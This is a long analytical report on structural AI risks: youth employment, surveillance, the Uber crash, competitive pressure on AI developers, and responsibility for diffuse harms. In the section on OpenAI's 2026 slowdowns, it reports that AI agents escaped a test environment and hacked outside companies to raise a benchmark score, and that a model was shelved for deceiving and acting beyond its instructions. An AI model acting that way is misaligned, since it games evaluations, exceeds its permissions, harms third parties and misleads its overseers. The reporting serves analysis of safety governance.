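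Identifiable firms set these prices, and a dominant supplier could change its market by cutting its own, so the harm fails the single-agent test. The prediction about markets has partly come true. The markets for chips and cloud computing are concentrated, partly because of high fixed costs, but imitation has so far kept the market for models competitive.

### Fewer jobs, or fewer first jobs?

Total employment shows little sign that AI is displacing workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to large language models. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group.

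Researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale, writing for Brookings, also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Few workers report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said this had happened to them since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion. That 3% is fewer than 40 people, and workers can't always know why an employer cut their job. The question also misses graduates who were never hired.

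The trouble seems to be among those graduates. In the ADP data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% over the full period.

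Employers caused this mostly by hiring fewer beginners. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

France has a similar pattern. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports on a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC, which covered more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap shrinks with age. But Banque de France's *Generative AI* adds that contracts are also ending less often, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

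Some graduates may be settling for worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares new graduates by how exposed their subjects are to AI. It estimates that for the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

However, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Because unemployment among new graduates always rises in summer, they compared national household survey data for June, July and August with the same months in earlier years. The rate did not rise significantly relative to those years, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted work but weren't looking for it raised the rate by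 nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

The two findings can partly be reconciled. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café earns less but is not unemployed, and a problem confined to certain subjects may be hard to see in an average for all graduates.

### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford research institute SIEPR cites two papers that find hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those dates, when AI could do little of the work. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners less attractive to employers because they learn more slowly away from their colleagues.

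Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after adjusting for other differences between them. The table gives their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Employment growth relative to the least exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
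| Opportunity to work from home | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but adjusting for education removes about half of it. This is hard to interpret because exposure and education are so closely correlated. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates. If something else has hurt educated young people, such as schooling lost during the pandemic, −9 is the fairer estimate. But AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that people acquire at university. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

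The gap between occupations was also moving before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their relative level in 2018 and 2019. The decline continued after interest rates began to fall.

The most specific evidence for AI as the cause comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate uses that replace a worker's effort from those that assist it. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to the model, and occupations where it mainly assists did not show the same decline. We would not expect that difference if interest rates were the cause.

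However, the ADP sample may exaggerate the problem because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data, but only about 2 points in a large government survey, where the true gap could have been zero. Brookings describes another study, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, in which unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations.

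All of these comparisons use the kind of work people do to estimate AI's effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead identified who had adopted it. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as accountancy, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. They then compared how adopters and non-adopters fared before and after chatbots arrived.

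Early-career jobs in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut those jobs more than other workplaces. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out any larger than 2%, even though many users said chatbots saved them time. Most of them spent the saved time on other tasks at work.

An American study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum reached the opposite result about hiring. According to AI World's summary, the study used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and found that firms adopting AI sharply slowed their hiring of juniors from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. It identified these firms by their advertisements for staff who would integrate AI into the business. Humlum and Vestergaard, who asked workers directly, doubt that job advertisements capture the use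 of a general tool like a chatbot very well.

The Danish result is strong evidence against blaming AI for the missing jobs, but it is weaker evidence against structural effects, because those could reach firms that use AI and firms that don't. A small accountancy firm without chatbots might stop hiring trainees because it is losing clients to a firm that has them, or because it expects to buy the software next year. Comparing the two firms would then show no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list both anticipation and market-wide effects as weaknesses of such comparisons. But almost any null result could be explained away like this, so the explanation needs its own evidence. The Danish data also end in 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI.

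### Who bears the cost?

Wages might fall even if workers keep their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on top earners. The estimated total loss was $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

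This is nearly the reverse of the ADP result, in which employment changed but pay hardly did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in base pay among people who stayed in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not confined to the young. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, so some losses could be hidden. The Danish evidence also weighs against a large effect on pay. The effect on wages is best treated as unsettled until other researchers reproduce Apollo's estimate.

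If employers do save on wages, much of the loss to workers is a gain to somebody else. French firms expect AI to make them more productive and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but Genre and Parpais report that the firms don't expect to cut prices significantly. That suggests owners would keep much of the gain. As with other transfers, the outcome is not Pareto-inferior.

The loss of entry-level jobs could eventually hurt employers too. Suppose a firm spends 30 to train a beginner, who then brings in 50 more than her pay. Half of all trainees leave for a rival after training, so the firm's expected return is only 25. The firm used to train her anyway because she also did routine work worth 15, which raised the expected return to 40. If AI now does that work for almost nothing, the firm can expect to lose 5 by training her.

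No firm then has a reason to train anybody, although each trainee would still be worth 20 more to employers as a group than she cost. A few years later, all the firms would be short of experienced staff. They would be better off if they all kept training, but a firm that did so alone would mostly benefit its rivals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the routine tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. But the shortage of experienced workers is a prediction, and the numbers in this example are invented.

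Employers clearly make the hiring decisions, and DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes that companies sometimes cite AI to cover other reasons for redundancies. The problem is still structural in that if one employer hired more graduates, the prospects of graduates in general would hardly change.

The effect is still small for the economy as a whole. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates that if every young worker missing from AI-exposed jobs had become unemployed, the US unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. The prediction about work has partly come true. Fewer young people are getting AI-exposed jobs in at least three countries, and AI is a plausible contributor, but the evidence doesn't show that AI is displacing workers generally or how much of the decline it has caused.

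### Cheaper surveillance

Until recently, the labor needed to watch and listen to people protected their privacy. A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all live would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so most of it went unseen. Dafoe describes how AI can reduce video of a busy square to a digital record of who was there, when, and what they were doing. Language models can transcribe and search conversations that nobody would have had time to listen to. The Maven system that the United States used in Iran shows how far a well-funded government can take this kind of automated analysis.

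When a government uses such a system to track its opponents, or a company secretly records its customers, someone has chosen to invade people's privacy and usually benefits from it. AI makes both practices cheaper, but they are misuse, or at least deliberate policy, and an order to stop would end them.

Privacy can also disappear through a series of reasonable choices. For example, an insurer might have five drivers who cost it 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, 300. Then AI makes it cheap to judge people's driving from their phones, and the insurer offers each driver a price based on their own record. Every driver dislikes being tracked and counts it as a loss of 20.

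The two safest drivers accept, because they save 200 and 100. The three who remain cost 400 on average, so the insurer has to charge them that. The third driver now saves 100 by accepting. The last two would then pay 450 each, so the fourth accepts to save 50. Only the worst driver stays untracked, and the insurer can work out how she drives from her refusal.

The drivers still pay 1,500 between them, so the new premiums only move money from bad drivers to good ones. The group also loses privacy worth 80. A single driver who refuses tracking on principle pays more and protects nobody else. The safest driver is better off by 180, so the outcome isn't Pareto-inferior, and tracking could do some good if it made people drive more carefully. The insurer is also an identifiable firm that chose to offer the scheme, although a competitor might have taken its safest customers if it hadn't.

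Technology does not always reduce privacy. Dafoe cites the view that information technology has plausibly weakened people's privacy from authorities but strengthened their privacy from peers. Someone with an embarrassing illness can ask a chatbot about it without the neighbours finding out, though the company that runs the chatbot may keep a record. Encryption also lets people send messages that a powerful government may struggle to read.

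The prediction about privacy has partly come true. AI has made it easier to turn recordings and scattered data into knowledge about individuals, which is the mechanism Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed. But this is evidence of what the technology can do, not of how much privacy people have lost, or how much of the loss came from choices like the drivers' rather than from deliberate surveillance.

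## Does competition make developers and armed forces accept unsafe AI?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked how competition and other pressures affect decisions about AI. Their main example was the Uber crash of March 2018, which they traced to engineers who had switched off the emergency brake under career and market pressure. Federal investigators finished their report nine months after the article came out. The report strongly supports looking for earlier causes, but gives much less support to the idea that competition was the most important one.

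### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, was approaching at about 45 miles per hour (mph). Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as safety driver, and was supposed to take over if needed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

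| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and the system doesn't predict that she will enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | The system finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system holds off braking for one second |
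| 0.2 | The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car detected the pedestrian early but never recognised her as one. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers routinely encountered such people. The commentators who first blamed the car's perception were partly right, and the 2019 article dismissed them too quickly.

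The article also speaks of one emergency brake, but the car had two systems that could have braked.

Uber's own system was designed to wait for a second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. If it then could not avoid the crash within its braking limit, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. That worry was reasonable, because Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. By the time the system detected the danger to Herzberg, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limit. But a rough calculation suggests that braking at that limit immediately would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, if the brakes had taken full effect at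 once.

Volvo's factory-fitted braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got a similar result with a real car and a crash dummy. So the article's central factual claim, that a working brake would probably have saved her, holds for Volvo's brake.

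### Was competition the reason?

Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching Volvo's system off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

Business Insider, citing employees and internal documents, reported that Uber's self-driving unit also turned off emergency braking features partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to take a ride around April. This is compatible with the technical explanation, because false alarms make the ride jerky, which would spoil a demonstration. But employees feel pressure to please their boss even in companies with no competitors. The link to the market is indirect, in that Khosrowshahi was reportedly considering cutting the unit because its prospects were poor.

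Uber's changes after the crash suggest that the technical obstacles were real but not very hard to remove. By December 2018 its engineers had moved their radar to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. They also removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. The engineers could presumably have done some of this earlier if the company had asked them to.

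A better example of safety giving way to speed is Uber's decision to remove the second employee from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made the recording easier, and that using one person per car allowed it to run more test cars. We would expect this from a company racing its competitors, but also from any company that wanted more testing for the same wages.

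The change left nobody to notice that Vasquez wasn't watching the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided or softened the crash. But people are very bad at supervising a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable, which the NTSB calls *automation complacency*. Uber filmed its drivers and rarely checked the recordings, though it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job.

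The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported. This closely resembles the structural argument, except that Sumwalt was describing actions and decisions within a single organisation.

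The rules provide better evidence of a structural cause. The national road safety regulator had no standards for automated driving systems and only invited developers to send in reports on their own safety. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Arizona had no process for checking a company's safety plans before it started testing, so a careless developer could get onto the state's roads as easily as a careful one. These incentives applied to any company in Uber's position.

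The evidence supports the structural reading in two respects. The death had important causes well before the last step, and weak regulation made those causes more likely. There is less evidence that market competition contributed, and nothing suggests that Uber was in an equilibrium it could not leave. When it resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and monitored the drivers in real time.

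### The criminal cases

Prosecutors considered only the last step, the crash itself. Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that in March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, warned that the decision did not exonerate the company or put its conduct beyond criticism. Uber had already settled with the family of Elaine Herzberg, the woman who was killed. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* takes its title from what Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had told employees several times in one meeting.

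Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as described in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the television show played on another, which was on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was only a matter of time once it put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had one job, to keep her eyes on the road.

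### Weapons at machine speed

Armed forces would face pressure from their enemies to accept unsafe AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who was well aware that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. Work thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and it was then "at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed".

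If every government followed this policy, none would go first, but the restraint would last only if each knew what the others were doing. A drone may look the same from outside whether a person or a program chooses its target, so a government could mistake a rival's experiment for a finished weapon. A government might also start building early as a precaution because it fears being months behind if a rival goes first. The rival would then have evidence that its adversary had started.

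There is also no clear line between a weapon that helps a soldier and one that replaces the soldier's decision. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, can search an area for enemy radar and dive onto a transmitter without a further order. American policy does not forbid such weapons, but a Defense Department directive, reissued in 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The level considered appropriate may change if an enemy becomes able to act faster.

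The American campaign in Iran in 2026 is poor evidence for Work's prediction, because the Maven system speeds up human decisions without making the weapons autonomous. Iran was also not the kind of rival Work had in mind. The United States seems to have wanted the speed because it was useful, and an armed force can adopt AI for that reason even if no adversary has done so first. The understanding with China on keeping humans involved might slow a race towards full autonomy. But the two countries haven't agreed on what "involved" means, so a person who approves hundreds of suggestions an hour could satisfy it, and that person would find it about as hard to stay alert as Vasquez did.

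Work's prediction therefore remains untested. Confirming it would require showing that a government lowered its safety requirements for a weapon because of what a rival had deployed or seemed about to deploy.

### What experts expected

Many experts think the danger from competition is serious. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 of them in late 2025 using the *Delphi method*, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", which covers races between developers or states that make it more likely that they will release unsafe and error-prone systems. It tied for the highest average severity. These are the four risks with the highest scores:

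| Risk | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if practices stay the same | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an event could qualify without causing any deaths.

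The experts apparently think the danger from competition is easier to reduce than the other dangers. Their estimate for competitive dynamics fell by nearly three-fifths when they assumed pragmatic and cost-effective mitigations, while their estimates for the other three dangers each fell by less than half. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who pictured a treaty between the United States and China would expect a larger effect than one who pictured a voluntary code.

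When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top three concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five risks chosen most often. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. This is easier to reconcile with the severity ratings if a race is seen as a cause of harm, because someone who fears that a race will produce a terrible cyberattack might list the cyberattack. Also, every expert could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern, but only those with expertise in a risk rated its severity, and they may have been more worried about it than their colleagues were.

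These are estimates of what might happen, and they predate an unusually eventful year for AI developers.

### Developers who say they can't slow down alone

Developers had already allowed for competition in their safety commitments. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework set conditions on such adjustments, including a public announcement. A clause like this prevents one careless company from gaining a permanent advantage, but it also gives every other company a reason to relax its safeguards once one company has done so.

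In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The tools would be there in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories think no laboratory can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Many American developers and officials also fear that slowing down would let China take the lead.

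This statement is direct testimony from people who do the work, and it closely matches the race models. It is also a convenient belief for employees of fast-moving companies, because it makes governments responsible for slowing down. Still, the signatories asked for an arrangement that could bind their own employers, which makes their statement more credible than an argument against regulation would be. OpenAI soon provided a better test of whether a company could slow down by itself.

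### OpenAI slows down three times

A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Deepa Seetharaman reported that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences.

On 7 August OpenAI slowed the release of a new model, Astra, which had not been involved in the breach. The company could not rule out that Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

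The delay was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). By then OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. Such a block matters because a model can do damage before release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

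The most expensive decision probably came on 28 September, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further instructions.

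These decisions contradict the strongest claim about competition, that no laboratory can slow down alone. OpenAI did so three times in about ten weeks. In August, its main rival, Anthropic, said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. In June, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Supporting a pause for everybody while declining to pause alone is consistent, and it is also how a company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave. But Anthropic's stated reason was that its safeguards were good enough, and if that was true, competition is not needed to explain the decision.

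OpenAI was also in a good position to wait. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, that same month. Customers who wanted its latest technology already had something new to buy. A company loses much less by cancelling an upgrade than by holding back the only product that can match a rival's. OpenAI brought out another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that a leading company can give up weeks of progress for safety. A company that had fallen behind, or that needed to stop for a year, would face a harder choice.

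### When safety sells

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that competition must work against safety, and argue that markets and regulation can reward safety. Uber's experience partly supports them. After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, Arizona's governor barred it from testing there, and it closed its operation in Tempe. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, Uber was limiting its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The company lost many times more than any time it had gained by putting one person in each car. However, NHPR notes that the death also forced other companies to slow down, so Uber's carelessness delayed careful developers too.

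GPT-6.1 Astra also fits their argument. Gangwar writes that people expected it to be especially good at handling tasks without human help. A customer who delegates work to such a model won't want one that lies about what it has done or opens programs without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so a scandal could have been expensive.

Competition for staff can also push companies towards safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios in August that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several people in charge of safety had already left, including the previous head of safety systems. If skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety, a company that neglects it may lose the people it needs to stay ahead.

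The market protects outsiders much less than it protects customers. Hugging Face was the victim of a test it had not agreed to, so it could not punish OpenAI by declining to buy the product. The same was true of Elaine Herzberg, who was not Uber's customer. Lawsuits and regulators can make a company pay for such harm, but usually only after the harm has happened and only if somebody can trace it to the company. Freedman also expects that market pressure and the difficulty of checking whether a model is safe will affect how long the new caution lasts.

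The prediction that competition leads developers to accept unsafe AI has therefore partly come true. Developers say openly that they are under pressure to move fast, and at least one has safety rules that take its rivals' behaviour into account. But the decisions of 2026 show that the pressure can be resisted for a while, and weak supervision inside and outside Uber contributed more than competition did to the crash that was supposed to be the clearest case.

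## Who is responsible when no one person is at fault?

After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although investigators had also found failings at the company and in the rules. Writers on structural risk, by contrast, sometimes describe harms as nobody's fault. Before accepting that about a particular harm, it helps to ask why no one seems to be at fault.

### Why there may be no obvious culprit

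Suppose a company has built an AI agent that manages hospital prescriptions. Its safety team asks for eight more weeks of testing, but a rival is about to release a similar product, so the company releases its agent at once. The agent confuses some patients with others, and 500 people fall ill. If no employee stands out as the culprit, any of these may be true:

- **Nobody did wrong.** The company had already tested as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask, and the fault appeared only in circumstances that no tester would have thought of.
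- **Many people did small wrongs.** An engineer skipped a check, a manager shortened a review, a salesperson played down a warning, and the hospital ignored the instructions.
- **Somebody did a serious wrong, but nobody can tell who.** An employee switched off a safeguard, and the company kept no record of who had access to it.
- **The company is at fault although no employee is.** Everyone followed the company's procedures in good faith, and the procedures led to a reckless decision.

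A voting rule can put a company at fault when none of its people are. Suppose three directors vote separately on whether an AI agent's testing, security and withdrawal plan are good enough, and the company releases the agent if a majority approves each item. Each director finds a different item inadequate, so every item passes by two votes to one. The company releases the agent, even though each director, deciding alone, would have delayed it.

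Harm can also happen without any wrongdoing. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) imagines a freak stampede in a town centre. An unforeseeable flow of pedestrians causes injuries, although the walkers, the police and the local government all behave properly. List sees no responsibility to assign here, any more than after a natural disaster.

Taken literally, "no culpable actor" describes only cases like the stampede. If many people each did a small wrong, there are many culpable actors, and a culprit who escapes detection is still culpable. The directors' vote has no culpable actor only if a company can't be culpable. Dafoe's remark that it is hard to fault any one individual or group for the harms of the combustion engine applies at least as well to cases where many people did small wrongs as to cases where no one did wrong.

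### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the name *problem of many hands* for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a harm to which many people contributed a little. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) was concerned with governments, where many officials shape each decision. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to ask whether each official's action helped to cause the result and whether that official acted knowingly and freely.

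Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) applied the problem to software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains why machine learning makes it worse. Different people may choose the data, define the task, select the type of model, train it and decide what counts as a good result. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained for general use. The prescription agent might have been trained on data that a supplier collected years earlier for another purpose, and learned from it to treat similar names as the same person.

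Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such a fault as a solvable technical challenge, not a limit on what anyone can know. Good records would help to identify an employee who switched off a safeguard, so a company that chooses not to keep them is partly to blame if no one can tell who did it.

Nissenbaum identified three more barriers to accountability, and the company could use each as a defence. It could say that bugs are inevitable, that the computer made the mistake, or that the hospital had accepted terms of service that ruled out any claim for damages. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a computer and a bullet can both help to cause harm but neither intends anything. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more plausible, because even a well-trained statistical model makes some errors. But a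 person still has to decide what error rate is acceptable for prescriptions.

In their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands more narrowly. They say it arises when we can reasonably hold a collective responsible for an outcome but can't reasonably hold any individual responsible. That covers the directors' vote if the company is responsible for the release, but not the skipped check or the shortened review, because the engineer and the manager each did something wrong.

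Van de Poel and colleagues also distinguish five meanings of responsibility. Three concern the past: having to account for what happened, deserving blame, and being liable to put it right. The other two are an obligation to bring something about and the virtue of readily taking on such obligations with good judgment. The company may therefore owe the patients an explanation and compensation even if nobody deserves blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg also described a category of group liability without fault, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*.

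Individual blame may still seem too small for the harm. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, the damage often exceeds the total we can fairly blame on the individuals involved. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, had objected that Thompson's earlier work was too quick to find such shortfalls.

Small contributions can be more serious than they look. Suppose 100 employees each skipped a check that had a 1% chance of revealing the fault in the prescription agent. An employee who did the check would probably have found nothing, but with 500 patients at risk, that one check would have saved five of them from illness on average.

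### A machine that its makers can't predict

A different problem could arise with only one person involved. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If an ordinary machine works as its manual describes, the operator knows what it will do and is responsible for the results; otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns upsets this division because it keeps changing after it leaves the factory.

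Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and missing a meeting proves expensive. The building's owner gave no bad command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Reading its program would not have helped much, because a neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections rather than as a list of rules. Some mistakes are also unavoidable when a system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for everything it does, and calls this the *responsibility gap*.

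Matthias's gap differs from the problem of many hands, in which too many people share control. The gap arises because nobody has enough control, so it would remain even if one person had designed, built, owned and operated the lift. Structural risk can arise even when machines behave predictably. The submarine-tracking system in the nuclear example frightens the rival state because it works as its owner expects.

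The prescription agent's makers could not have predicted which patients it would confuse. But they knew that it would make mistakes and that its testing was unfinished. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He also assumes that society can't realistically do without learning machines. Even if that is true in general, the company could have done without this one for eight weeks.

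### "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have"

Thompson rejects the company's most tempting defence, that its rival was going to release a similar agent anyway, and calls it the *excuse from alternative cause*. If it excused the company, it would also excuse the rival, which could say the same about the company. Both would escape responsibility for something each freely chose to do. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm had there been no other sufficient cause. By that standard, the company's release caused the illnesses even if the rival's agent would have caused just as many.

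The company might also say that competition left it no choice. Thompson compares such claims to Aristotle's example of a captain in a storm, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, but we judge it against the alternatives. If a delay would have bankrupted the company, it was at least somewhat like the captain, but the comparison is absurd if a delay would have cost it only a few weeks of sales. A leading developer can sometimes wait without serious harm to its business, as OpenAI could with GPT-6.1 Astra.

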